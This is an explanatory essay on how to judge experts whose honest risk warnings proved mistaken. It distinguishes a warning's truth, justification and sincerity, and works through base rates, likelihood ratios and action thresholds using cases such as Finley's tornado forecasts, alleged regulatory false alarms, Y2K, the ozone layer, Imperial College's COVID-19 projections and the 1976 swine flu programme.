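# How to judge experts who honestly warned of a risk and proved mistaken

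## What does a risk warning claim, and in what ways can it be mistaken?

A risk warning is a statement that a harm may occur, made so that someone will act on it. Volcanologists warn of eruptions, epidemiologists of pandemics, intelligence analysts of attacks, engineers of structural failures, and some computer scientists of the AI systems they help to build. Often the harm does not occur. People then tend to conclude all at once that the expert was wrong, that she should have known better, and perhaps that she never believed the warning herself. None of these conclusions follows from the others. An expert can be wrong after careful work or right by luck, and she may have been honest or dishonest in either case.

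Suppose an engineer inspects an old earth dam above a small town and tells the owner, "This dam has a 10% chance of failing within five years unless you repair it."

### The parts of the warning

With that sentence, the engineer tells the owner something about the dam and presses the owner to act. In *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic*, a formal study of what people do by speaking, Searle and Vanderveken (1985) treat both as normal features of warning. Someone who warns you that a bull is about to charge asserts that it is, takes for granted that this would be bad for you, and normally wants you to get out of the way.

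A warning can be mistaken because it contains an assertion. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin began by contrasting stating a fact with performing an act in speech, such as betting or apologising. A statement is true or false, whereas an apology can misfire or be insincere but is not called false. Warnings did not fit this contrast. Austin observed in *How To Do Things with Words* that if someone warns that a bull is about to charge and it doesn't, the speaker has still given a warning, which need not be insincere but would naturally be called "false or (better) mistaken". A warning can therefore be mistaken, as a statement can, or misfire or be insincere, as an apology can, and it can have either kind of fault without the other.

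The engineer's sentence contains more claims than the one about the bull. In it she states or implies a hazard, its probability and severity, a time frame, a condition and some advice, and she can be wrong about any of these while being right about the rest.

The hazard is whatever could do the harm and how it would do it, so "failure" alone is too vague. The *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) of the US Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that owns many dams in the western states, describe how its engineers write a short narrative of each way a dam could fail before anyone quantifies the risk. In their example, water seeps through fractured rock under one end of the dam and carries soil away. The resulting cavities join up, efforts to stop the leak fail, the crest gives way and the reservoir escapes. If an engineer warned of this and the dam was instead destroyed by a flood pouring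 over the top, she would have been right that the dam would fail but wrong about the hazard.

A warning has to give both a probability and a horizon, the period within which the harm may occur. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, notes that risk can mean simply the probability that a system fails in a given time frame. Without the five-year horizon, the owner would learn very little from the 10% figure, since almost any neglected dam will fail eventually. If the danger is the same every year, 10% over five years comes to about 2.1% a year. The warning would not cover a collapse in the seventh year, even if the collapse seemed to vindicate it.

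The engineer has not stated the severity, meaning how bad the harm would be, so the owner will make his own assumption. Suppose the flood would kill 50 people. Reclamation's engineers multiply the yearly probability of failure, here about 1 in 50, by the expected deaths, which gives about one death a year. A dam with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and 1,000 likely victims gets the same figure, though a warning that gave only its probability would sound far milder. Agencies that issue public alerts deliberately report severity and probability separately. Many use a common format, OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010). The World Meteorological Organization's guide to it, *CAP Alert Elements*, lists urgency, severity and certainty as separate entries, so a forecaster can mark a storm as an extraordinary threat to life without marking it as certain.

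The words "unless you repair it" make the sentence a conditional forecast, a forecast of what will happen if a stated condition holds. Here the condition is that the owner leaves the dam as it is. Searle and Vanderveken give the example of a five-dollar bet on a Republican victory that takes effect only if the Democrats nominate Carter. If the Democrats nominate somebody else, nobody wins or loses anything. On this model, if the owner repairs the dam, the engineer's forecast counts as neither a success nor a failure. Searle and Vanderveken contrast this with a bet on a whole if-then statement, which one wins or loses depending on whether the statement is true. Logicians often count an if-then statement as true whenever its "if" part is false. On that reading, every repaired dam would be a success for the engineer who warned about it, which is much too generous. *Threats, Warnings, and Assertions*,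 a handbook chapter on the same kinds of speech, reaches the compatible view that unconditional warnings are generally assertions, while conditional ones are best explained as several speech acts combined.

The engineer also advises repairing the dam. That advice depends on the facts, the costs and what the owner cares about. The engineer could be right about the 10% and still advise badly if, say, keeping the reservoir a few metres lower would remove most of the danger at a fraction of the price.

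### Four possible results

Suppose the owner does nothing, so the condition holds, and five years pass. Comparing what the engineer said with what happened to the dam gives four possibilities.

| | The dam fails | The dam stands |
|---|---|---|
| **The engineer warns** | Correct warning | False alarm |
| **The engineer reassures, or gives no warning** | Miss | Correct reassurance |

Meteorologists have long sorted forecasts this way. In the spring of 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast tornadoes in 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, puts his 2,803 forecasts into the same kind of table: 28 correct warnings, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct reassurances. Finley was right 96.6% of the time. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that Finley would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had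 always predicted "no tornado".

Gilbert's objection works because tornadoes are rare. Their base rate, meaning how often they happen in comparable cases, was 1.8% (51 of 2,803). When the base rate of an event is low, anyone can build an impressive record by always reassuring people, but they will miss every event that occurs. A farmer who listened to Finley learned a good deal, even though 72 of his 100 warnings were false alarms, because a tornado followed 28% of his warnings and under 1% of his reassurances.

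A table like Finley's also leaves out what the forecaster actually said. Finley had said that conditions in a district were "favorable for tornadoes" or unfavourable, and when he counted his successes he treated the first as a prediction that a tornado would appear. But a day can be favourable for tornadoes and pass without one. Similarly, if the dam stands, the engineer's warning counts as a false alarm, and the table doesn't show that she put the risk at 10%. The label "false alarm" describes the outcome and leaves open whether she said anything false.

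### True, justified, sincere

We can ask whether an expert's warning about a dam was true, justified and sincere. Its truth depends on the dam itself. It was justified if the evidence and methods available when she gave it supported it, and sincere if she said what she believed, with the confidence she had.

The answers vary independently. Suppose the 10% were instead a flat prediction that the dam will fail within five years if nobody repairs it. The owner again does nothing, and what happens to the dam shows whether the prediction was correct. All eight combinations of answers can occur in this case.

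| The case | True? | Justified? | Sincere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments show rapid erosion, the engineer reports it in earnest, and the dam fails. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instruments show rapid erosion. The engineer privately thinks the dam sound but wants the repair contract, so she warns anyway. The dam fails. | Yes | Yes | No |
| The engineer opens another dam's file by mistake and warns in earnest. This dam fails for reasons of its own. | Yes | No | Yes |
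| The engineer has no evidence, thinks the dam sound and invents the danger to get the contract. The dam fails. | Yes | No | No |
| Instruments show rapid erosion and the engineer reports it in earnest. A ledge of rock that nobody could have known about stops the erosion. | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same instruments and the same ledge, but the engineer thinks the dam sound and warns only for the contract. | No | Yes | No |
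| The engineer misplaces a decimal point and warns in earnest. The dam stands. | No | No | Yes |
| The engineer invents the danger to get the contract. The dam stands. | No | No | No |

An engineer who invents a danger has lied even if the dam then collapses and her warning proves true. A lie is usually understood as a statement the speaker believes to be false. The engineer who was wrong because of the hidden ledge and the one who misplaced a decimal point both made honest errors, since they believed the false things they said. Only the second could have avoided her error by checking her work.

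The Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford gave a famous example of a reassurance that was sincere but unjustified. A shipowner has doubts about an old ship, talks himself out of them and sends it to sea, where it sinks with everyone aboard. He really did believe the ship was sound, but in the passage that The Marginalian (2017) reprints, Clifford replies that "the sincerity of his conviction can in no wise help him", because he had stifled his doubts instead of investigating them. In lines printed in the University of Notre Dame's *Can Beliefs Be Unethical?*, Clifford adds that if the ship had arrived safely, the owner would have been just as guilty and "would only have been not found out". His belief would then have been true, but the evidence for it would have been just as thin. Many people balk at the claim that the outcome makes no difference to the owner's guilt, since the drowned passengers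 seem to matter. One can accept this objection and still agree that a safe arrival would not have given the owner better grounds for sending the ship out.

*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) draws similar distinctions for weather forecasts, separating consistency (whether the forecast matches what the forecaster thinks), quality (whether it matches the weather) and value (whether it helps the people who use it). Consistency is close to sincerity, and quality to truth. Value differs from both, since an accurate forecast may arrive too late to help anybody. Justification is not listed separately, perhaps because forecasters issue so many forecasts that bad methods soon show up as bad quality. An engineer's single warning about a dam doesn't provide a record of results like this, so people have to examine her reasons directly.

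### What "10%" means

Once the warning includes the 10% again, it is harder to say whether it is true. A probability of this kind is a degree of confidence, from 0% if the engineer rules the failure out to 100% if she is certain of it. At 10%, she is as confident that the dam will fail as she would be of drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten without looking.

She did not read the number off a gauge. Reclamation's engineers break a failure into steps and multiply together the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened. The engineer in the example might put it at 50% that the reservoir reaches a critical level in the next five years, 50% that seepage then begins to carry soil away, 80% that nothing in the ground stops it, and 50% that crews fail to halt the leak in time:

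0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1

Engineers can seldom look up frequencies for steps like these. Reclamation's estimators usually start from even odds or a reference frequency, then move up or down as the team lists reasons why the step is more or less likely. The agency acknowledges critics who object that this practice relies too heavily on fallible judgement and that many cognitive biases can skew it. It replies that an estimate that is off by a factor of two or three should make little practical difference to the decision. That is a fair defence of using such estimates to choose which dam to repair first, but it also means that an estimate of 10% doesn't rule out 5% or 20%.

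The owner can check the engineer's figure against the base rate of dam failures. In *Estimated Rates of Failure for Dams in the United States*, Dupuis, de Melo and Rix (2023) divided an estimated 2,694 failures by 5.6 million dam-years, a dam-year being one dam in service for one year. This gives 0.00048 failures per dam-year, or about a 0.24% chance of failure over five years. The engineer's figure is about forty times higher. She could still be right, because she has inspected this dam and the average includes thousands of dams that gave nobody cause for worry. But a figure so far above the average needs strong evidence, and the owner would be right to ask what she saw.

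He should also ask which dams are comparable. Timber dams have failed at about eight times the average rate, and dams of all kinds have failed at nearly four times the average rate in their first five years. Dupuis and colleagues count any recorded uncontrolled release of water as a failure, whatever its consequences. The engineer has in mind a breach that drowns people, so the base rate for his warning must be lower. They describe their rates as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

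The dam is still standing after five years, and nobody has done any work on it. This counts slightly against the engineer's figure, but much less than the owner thinks in saying she was wrong, because she put the chance that it would stand at 90%. If she gives the same warning about ten dams and her figure is exactly right, about nine will stand, and the owner's reasoning would count her wrong about all of those. A collapse would not have proved her right either, since it would have fitted a 50% or 90% chance of collapse better than her 10%.

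Whether the engineer's "10%" is false depends on what the number describes. If it reports only her own confidence, it is false when she is more or less confident than that, so its truth is a matter of her sincerity. If it describes how confident the evidence entitles anyone to be, it is false when the evidence supports a different figure, so its truth is a matter of justification. If it means that one in ten dams in this condition fails within five years, it is true or false whatever anyone believes, but checking it requires a large group of such dams.

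The number rests on plainer claims that are easier to test, such as that soil is moving under the dam and that people live in the path of the flood. If the owner has the foundation drilled and the cores come up as sound, dry rock where the engineer had reported a leak, she was mistaken about the hazard, and the owner doesn't have to wait five years to know it.

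## Was the warning wrong, still unsettled, or heeded in time?

The owner in the example left his dam alone for five years, so repairs could not explain why it was still standing. Real cases are harder to judge, because an owner who hears that his dam may fail will usually do something about it, and some harms, such as a cancer that takes thirty years to develop, are hard to see even when they happen. If a harm hasn't appeared, the warning may have been wrong, it may be too early to tell, or people may have acted in time.

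### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, tried to find out how many supposed false alarms were false. They wrote for a European Environment Agency series about early warnings that governments mostly ignored, such as those about asbestos. The series defends the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that governments may act against a suspected serious harm before the proof is complete. Critics object that the principle leads to much needless regulation. The editors of the first volume asked industry representatives for examples but received no suitable ones.

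Hansen and Tickner therefore searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", followed up references, and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases, most of them from a handful of authors who thought the public was being needlessly frightened.

Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk, for example with a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. High confidence starts at 67% on the scale they borrowed from the UN's climate panel. They looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for national reviews, and then for journal articles. Where experts still disagreed, Hansen and Tickner tended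 to reject the claim of a false positive.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | 31.8% | Acid rain, loss of the ozone layer |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | 36.4% | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | 12.5% | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | 8.0% | Nuclear power |
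| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | 6.8% | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | 4.5% | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, southern corn leaf blight |

Hansen and Tickner use the label "too narrow a definition" when critics had dismissed one danger and overlooked others. People who called the fear of nuclear power excessive, for instance, had considered accidents and radiation near the plants but not radioactive waste. The label "trade-off" applies when removing one risk creates another. Nitrites, for example, can form carcinogens in the body, but they also prevent botulism in bacon. In 1978 American regulators lowered the permitted level and required an additive that blocks the harmful reaction, which Hansen and Tickner consider sensible management of a real problem.

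Only four cases were left. In one, a new influenza strain resembling the deadly one of 1918 infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey in 1976. The US government decided to immunise the whole population and vaccinated about 40 million people before it stopped, but the epidemic never came. In another, the United States required warning labels in 1977 on saccharin, an artificial sweetener that had caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism behind those cancers appears irrelevant in humans.

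Food irradiation uses radiation to kill germs and insects. In 1968, American regulators withdrew their approval of irradiated canned bacon after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. They approved no further uses of irradiation until the 1980s. By then, a WHO review had found food irradiated at moderate doses to be safe. Hansen and Tickner count the case as a false positive only for consumers, because they found no similar evidence of safety for the workers who irradiate the food.

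In the fourth case, the US Department of Agriculture had more corn planted in 1971 because it expected southern corn leaf blight to ruin much of the harvest, as it had the year before. The blight did return, but it did far less damage than the department had expected, probably because the weather had changed.

These four warnings did not all fail in the same way. Scientists looked for the danger in saccharin and irradiation and found that it wasn't there. Nobody made a similar finding about swine flu. The epidemic did not arrive, which would often have happened even if the experts had judged its probability correctly.

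### How far to trust the count

Hansen and Tickner wanted to know how often precaution leads to needless regulation, so it made sense to leave out alarms that no regulator acted on. But a warning can be false even if governments ignored it. The 11 unregulated alarms include the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Large studies found no link, and health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. This false warning did damage, because vaccination rates in Britain fell, yet it is not among the four.

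The standard of proof matters even more. If the evidence makes it 60% likely that a chemical is harmless, the warning about it is probably false, but the case stays open under the 67% rule. If all 32 open cases turn out to be harmless, the number of false positives could rise from 4 to 36.

The test for a real risk was easier to meet. Hansen and Tickner class acid rain as a real risk because it had damaged some highly sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States. The official assessment they cite also found that most forest ecosystems were not known to be harmed. Someone who had warned of dying forests across the country would have been mostly wrong, but the case would still count as a real risk.

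Cox's *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) made a broader complaint of this kind about an earlier version of the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Cox objected that it labelled highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. In some cases, he wrote, the reviewers had treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values, or statistical associations as known causes. Such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which would help explain why the review found so few false positives. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but they stand by the result.

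They also take a side in the argument, concluding that fear of false positives is "misplaced". The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, a later chapter of the same volume, uses the 88 histories to argue for wider precaution. The people who nominated the cases tended to take the opposite side, and some of their nominations were poor, including the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer.

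The review shows that lists of famous false alarms need checking, because at least some of the best-known entries are wrong. It can't show how often warnings are false, which would require taking a fair sample of warnings, including the many that nobody remembers, and following each one to its outcome. It also doesn't support Hansen and Tickner's claim that false positives are rare compared with misses, since they never counted both in the same sample.

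### Mobile phones, revisited

Some of the cases left open more than a decade ago should be settled by now. Hansen and Tickner discussed mobile phones at length but left the case open because tumours can take decades to develop, few people had used phones for that long, and some small studies had found slightly more brain tumours among long-term users. In 2011 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the WHO, classed the radio waves that phones emit as possibly carcinogenic.

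In a later review commissioned by the WHO, *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk*, Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 63 studies of phones, transmitters and exposure at work. Mobile phone users were 1.01 times as likely as other people to develop a glioma, a type of brain tumour, with a margin of error from 0.89 to 1.13. The risk did not rise with years of use or hours of calls. In the studies least prone to bias, people who had used phones for ten years or more were 0.95 times as likely to develop a glioma.

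Karipidis and colleagues concluded with "moderate certainty" that phones probably do not cause these tumours. Elwood and Karipidis (2026), in *Health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields, and the World Health Organization's programme*, explain that this is the highest grade given to observational studies under the WHO's method. A higher grade would require a controlled experiment, and it isn't practical to assign people at random to decades of phone use. They also report that glioma became slightly less common in New Zealand between 1995 and 2020, while phones became almost universal. The figures are enough to rule out a 15% increase in risk among all users, even if the tumours take twenty years to appear.

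The main evidence on the other side comes from rats. *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies* (Mevissen et al., 2025), also funded by the WHO, reported with high certainty that radio waves increased gliomas and a rare heart tumour in male rats. It relied heavily on one large American experiment. Korean and Japanese teams then repeated part of that experiment with the same strain of rat and found no increase, according to *Korean and Japanese studies agree that radiofrequency exposure does not cause cancer* (2026), a commentary by Australia's radiation safety agency, ARPANSA. ARPANSA concedes that 70 exposed rats in each study may be too few to reveal a small rise in such a rare tumour. However, the dose was fifty times the Australian limit for the public.

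Frank, Moskowitz and colleagues dispute this in *The Systematic Review on RF-EMF Exposure and Cancer by Karipidis et al*, alleging serious flaws in the human review. Karipidis works for ARPANSA and belongs to the commission whose exposure guidelines most countries follow, and critics think such overlaps compromise the reviewers' independence. These overlaps are a reason to read ARPANSA's assessment of the rat evidence with some care, but they matter less for tumour rates, which in several countries have not risen as the alarming studies implied they would.

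The question also remains officially open. According to EMF-Portal, a research database, an advisory group has urged IARC to reassess radio waves in the second half of the 2025–2029 period. But the meetings IARC (2026) lists in its July newsletter, through October 2027, are about cannabis smoking, lead and cadmium. Pappas reports in *RFK, Jr., is focusing attention on electromagnetic fields* (2026) that the US health department asked the public in September 2026 for information about harm from phones and Wi-Fi, including personal stories.

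The evidence that ordinary phone use doesn't cause brain tumours would now probably pass Hansen and Tickner's 67% test. But their total of four might not change, because wherever regulators never acted on the fear of tumours, a false warning would move from "the jury is still out" to "unregulated alarm".

Other open warnings may instead prove right. Hansen and Tickner left open the link between mad cow disease and its human form, yet *More or less precaution?* lists mad cow disease among hazards that are now widely known. Some cases remain largely unsettled. DEHP, a chemical that softens plastic, was also on the open list, and in June 2026 IARC's experts judged three related chemicals possibly carcinogenic but called the evidence in humans inadequate.

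### When people act on the warning

By 2022, governments had spent decades cutting the pollution that caused the ozone hole and acid rain. That year the American commentator Matt Walsh pointed out that people no longer talk about either problem, and suggested that neither had ever been much of a threat. This mistake is called the preparedness paradox, in which good preparation keeps the damage small, which then makes the preparation look unnecessary.

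A self-defeating forecast is one that leads people to prevent what it predicts. In the Bible, Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that their city will be destroyed, they repent, and God spares it. This makes Jonah furious, but most people who warn of a risk would be delighted to see it averted.

A harm counts as averted only if it would otherwise have occurred. An owner who repairs a dam that would have stood anyway has spent money without averting anything, but from the outside his repair looks the same as one that prevented a collapse.

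### The millennium bug

Many twentieth-century programs stored years as two digits, so 1999 was "99". Programmers warned that on 1 January 2000 these programs would read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate ages, debts and expiry dates, or stop working. Some people went much further and predicted blackouts, bank failures and food shortages.

Companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars worldwide on fixing the Y2K bug, about $100 billion of it in the United States. Programmers rewrote years with four digits or used a cheaper method called windowing, in which a program reads, for example, 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. Many organisations replaced their old systems.

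The night passed quietly, but there were some faults. The Pentagon lost the ability to process images from some of its spy satellites for several hours, and radiation-monitoring equipment failed at a Japanese nuclear plant. The worst known case came to light months later in Sheffield, England. A hospital computer had miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and 154 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Four babies with the syndrome were born to women who had been told their risk was low.

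Countries and businesses that spent little on Y2K repairs fared about as well as everyone else. Italy, Russia and South Korea had done much less than the United States or Britain, and had similarly few problems. An estimated 1.5 million small American businesses had made no repairs. On the first working day of 2000, the federal agency that supports small firms received about 40 calls about computer trouble, roughly as many as on a normal day. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that many organisations would have done better to wait and repair whatever broke.

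Defenders of the repairs reply that by 1999 the laggards could install software that other people had already paid to correct, and that some of them depended less on computers anyway. That is partly right, and it means the comparison understates what the repairs achieved. But it doesn't justify the predictions of collapse, because if unrepaired computers had been about to bring down whole economies, at least some of the least prepared countries would probably have suffered visibly.

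There were several warnings. The warning that two-digit dates would cause errors was true. The warning that large banks and governments had to repair their central systems was probably right too, since those systems could not have calculated correctly past the end of the century. The predictions of general collapse would almost certainly have proved false whatever people had done.

### The ozone layer

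In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs, and they tightened the limits until they had phased the gases out almost entirely.

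Scientists have to use models to estimate what would have happened if people had gone on using CFCs. Newman and colleagues did so in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), assuming that emissions of ozone-destroying gases grew by 3% a year. In their simulation, the world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020, compared with 1980, and 67% by 2065. By then, the midday summer sun in a city such as Washington would burn fair skin in about five minutes.

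The exact figures depend on the assumed 3% growth in emissions. Companies might have abandoned CFCs for other reasons, and governments would surely have acted once people began getting sunburned in five minutes. A 67% ozone loss is therefore too pessimistic as a forecast of what would have happened. But CFCs survive in the air for decades, so they would have kept accumulating even if emissions had not grown. The conclusion that the treaty averted serious harm therefore does not depend on the 3% assumption.

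### The Imperial College report

In *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, published on 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that an uncontrolled epidemic would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. They expected 81% of people to catch the virus and 0.9% of those infected to die. In Great Britain's population of about 65 million, that gives roughly 474,000 deaths. The full model followed the epidemic in more detail and produced a somewhat higher figure.

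The estimate was a forecast of what would happen if governments imposed no controls and people did not change their behaviour of their own accord, a situation Ferguson and colleagues called unlikely. They expected around 250,000 deaths if Britain isolated the sick and shielded the old but otherwise let the virus spread. With much stricter measures, they expected anything from several thousand to over 100,000 within two years, depending on the policy and on how easily the virus spread.

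Britain went into lockdown a week later. On 25 March Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths would probably now stay below 20,000. His earlier figure of 510,000 assumed no control measures, while the new one took the lockdown into account. The dam engineer's estimates would differ in the same way if they put the risk at 10% without repairs and later at 1% with them. Some commentators nevertheless announced that Ferguson had cut his forecast and so admitted a gigantic mistake. People still cite the 510,000 as a failed prediction, although Britain did take measures.

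### "Our warning prevented it"

A warner can abuse the defence that a warning was heeded in time. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a small American group that expected a flood to destroy much of the world on 21 December 1954. When the flood did not come, the group's leader announced that they had spread so much light during the night that God had called it off. She could have claimed to be right whether or not the flood came. To take the same excuse seriously from a programmer or an epidemiologist, people need some way to find out if it is false.

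One test is to look at people who did not act on the warning. The unprepared small businesses provided this comparison for the millennium bug, and Sweden, which kept most of its shops and schools for younger children open, provided one for COVID-19. In April 2020 Gardner and colleagues adapted Imperial's approach to Sweden in *Intervention strategies against COVID-19 and their estimated impact on Swedish healthcare capacity*. They forecast at least 96,000 deaths by 1 July without any controls, and thought Sweden's actual policies would reduce this by only about 15%, to roughly 82,000. About 5,500 people died. Swedes had kept their distance from one another far more than the model assumed, without being ordered to. This is strong evidence against crediting lockdowns with the whole gap between the forecast of 510,000 British deaths and the actual toll. It is much weaker evidence about what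 would have happened if people had carried on as normal.

Researchers can sometimes test the mechanism behind a warning even when they can't test whether the disaster would have happened. Before 2000, engineers set computer clocks forward and watched which programs failed. In 1987 a NASA aircraft flew from Chile into the ozone hole, and its instruments showed ozone falling steeply just where a reactive form of chlorine rose. For COVID-19, Ward and colleagues tested a large sample of people for antibodies in *SARS-CoV-2 antibody prevalence in England following the first peak of the pandemic* (2021). They estimated that 6% of the population had caught the virus by the summer of 2020 and that 0.9% of those infected had died. The death rate matched Imperial's assumption, and the great majority of people had not yet caught the virus. The leader of the flood group had no comparable measurement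 to support the prediction of a flood.

If precautions prevented harm, some harm should still appear where they came too late or were incomplete. The Antarctic ozone hole opened because CFCs had been building up for decades before the treaty. According to the UN's 2022 assessment, it should close in about 2066 if countries keep to the rules. The millennium bug also caused faults, such as the one in Sheffield. These confirm that the bug was real, but most were small and technicians repaired them quickly, which is hard to reconcile with the predictions of collapse.

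A warning is easiest to judge when the warner says beforehand what will happen if people act on it. In late 1999 American officials expected few computer failures at home, where repairs were nearly complete, and more in countries that had done little. The State Department let embassy staff leave Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Moldova for the New Year. The officials were right about the United States and wrong about those countries. The second result is more informative, because years of repairs could not explain the lack of failures there. Ferguson's figure of 20,000 deaths could be checked in the same way. Britain had locked down, as he assumed, but the official count had passed 40,000 by the first week of June, so this reassuring forecast proved wrong.

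## If the harm never came, was the warning unjustified?

The American vaccinations of 1976 can't explain why the swine flu epidemic never came, because the virus did not spread in other countries either, and most of those had no such programme. A warning can be justified even when the harm would not have occurred anyway. Whether it was depends on how likely the experts said the harm was, what evidence they had, and how serious the consequences of being unprepared would have been.

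### What one non-event shows

Suppose two engineers inspect a dam. Engineer A puts the chance that it will fail within five years at 10%, and engineer B puts it at 1%. The owner has no idea whom to believe, so he gives each a 50% chance of having the right figure. He does nothing, and the dam is still standing five years later.

Both engineers expected this. A gave it a 90% chance and B a 99% chance. The likelihood ratio is the probability of what happened if A is right, divided by its probability if B is right:

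0.90 ÷ 0.99 = 0.91

The owner multiplies his odds by this ratio. He began at even odds, so his odds on A are now 0.91 to 1, a probability of 0.91 ÷ 1.91, or about 48%. He started at 50%, so after five years he has learned almost nothing about which engineer to trust.

Other results would have taught him more.

| A's figure | B's figure | What happens | Likelihood ratio | Belief in A (from 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
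| 10% | 1% | One dam stands | 0.91 | 48% |
| 10% | 1% | Twenty dams stand | 0.15 | 13% |
| 10% | 1% | One dam fails | 10 | 91% |
| 90% | 1% | One dam stands | 0.10 | 9% |

A single dam failure changes the owner's judgment of A and B much more than a single survival does, because A thought failure was ten times as likely as B did, while they gave survival nearly the same probability. It would take about 24 surviving dams to offset one failure, so a long record of forecasts is much more useful than a single forecast.

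The figure for twenty dams assumes that they fail independently. If all twenty stand in one valley and it hardly rains for five years, their survival is closer to one observation than to twenty. Smaller probabilities are even harder to tell apart. If B says 1% and a third engineer says 0.1%, the survival of all twenty dams would lower the owner's belief in B only from 50% to 45%.

The last row of the table is different because A was nearly sure. "It never happened" is a weak objection to someone who said 10% and a strong one to someone who said 90%. The objection is hard to weigh when an expert spoke only of a "serious risk", because she could have meant either figure.

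### When a probable false alarm is worth acting on

Suppose that repairing a dam costs 1 million dollars and is certain to prevent a failure, which would cost 50 million. If the probability of failure is p, leaving the dam alone costs 50 × p million on average. Repairing it is the cheaper choice when

50 × p > 1, so p > 1/50 = 2%

This 2% is the action threshold, the probability above which the precaution is worth its cost. Meteorologists use the same reasoning, called the cost-loss model, to decide how likely frost must be before a fruit grower should protect the orchard.

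Suppose there are a hundred dams, each with a true risk of 5%. Repairing them all costs 100 million. Leaving them all alone costs 250 million on average, because about five will fail. The owners should therefore repair every dam, and all hundred warnings are justified, even though about 95 of the dams would have stood anyway. An engineer who wanted at least half her warnings to come true could not warn about any of these dams.

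The owner who can't choose between A and B is in a similar position. Averaging their figures gives him a 5.5% chance of failure, well above the threshold. After the dam has stood for five years, his estimate for the next five years drops only to 5.3%. Even if he watched twenty such dams stand and came to think that B was probably right, he would put the risk to another one at 2.2%. That is still just above the threshold, so he should pay for the repair.

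Precautions seldom work perfectly. If the repair prevented only half of all failures, the threshold would double to 4%, and any side effects would raise it further. The calculation also assumes that the owner must choose now or never. If the owner can wait a month at little risk and learn more, waiting may be better even at 5%. Because the threshold falls as the harm grows, the severity of the harm needs evidence as much as its probability does. Otherwise, anyone could make almost any precaution look worthwhile by inventing a large enough catastrophe.

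### The evidence from Fort Dix

*The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) is the fullest account of the 1976 decision. The next administration's health secretary commissioned the inquiry from Neustadt, a political scientist, and Fineberg, a physician, both at Harvard. They interviewed most of the people involved and admit that they wrote with hindsight.

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix fell ill. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in him and three other recruits. Doctors eventually traced thirteen cases of illness to the virus, and blood tests suggested that it had infected as many as 500 recruits. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), by David Sencer, the CDC's director in 1976, and Donald Millar, who managed its swine flu vaccination programme, gives a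 figure of over 200.

Either number meant that the virus could pass from person to person. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to it, and the similar virus of 1918 had killed about half a million Americans. In 1957 and 1968, strains that differed this much from earlier ones had caused pandemics. Many specialists also believed that pandemics occurred roughly every eleven years, so they expected another around 1979.

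There was also evidence against the warning. By March, doctors had looked for swine flu around Fort Dix, at other army camps, across the country and abroad, and had found no other outbreak. Even inside the camp, that winter's ordinary flu strain had displaced swine flu. The theory of regular cycles was based on three dates. No laboratory test could measure how deadly the virus was, but swine flu had been mild when it last circulated among people, in the 1920s.

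### From 2% to "will"

The CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March. Edwin Kilbourne, one of the country's leading influenza specialists, thought a pandemic very likely. Most of the others seem to have put the chance between 2% and 20%, but they told Neustadt and Fineberg this only afterwards. They did not argue about the numbers at the meeting, because they regarded them as personal judgements, not science.

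Three days later, Sencer finished a memorandum that told the government there was a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. On 15 March David Mathews, the health secretary, asked an official what the probability was, and the official replied, "Unknown." Nobody had found a new case in the previous five days, but that same morning Mathews wrote to the budget director that there "will be a major flu epidemic" and that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans.

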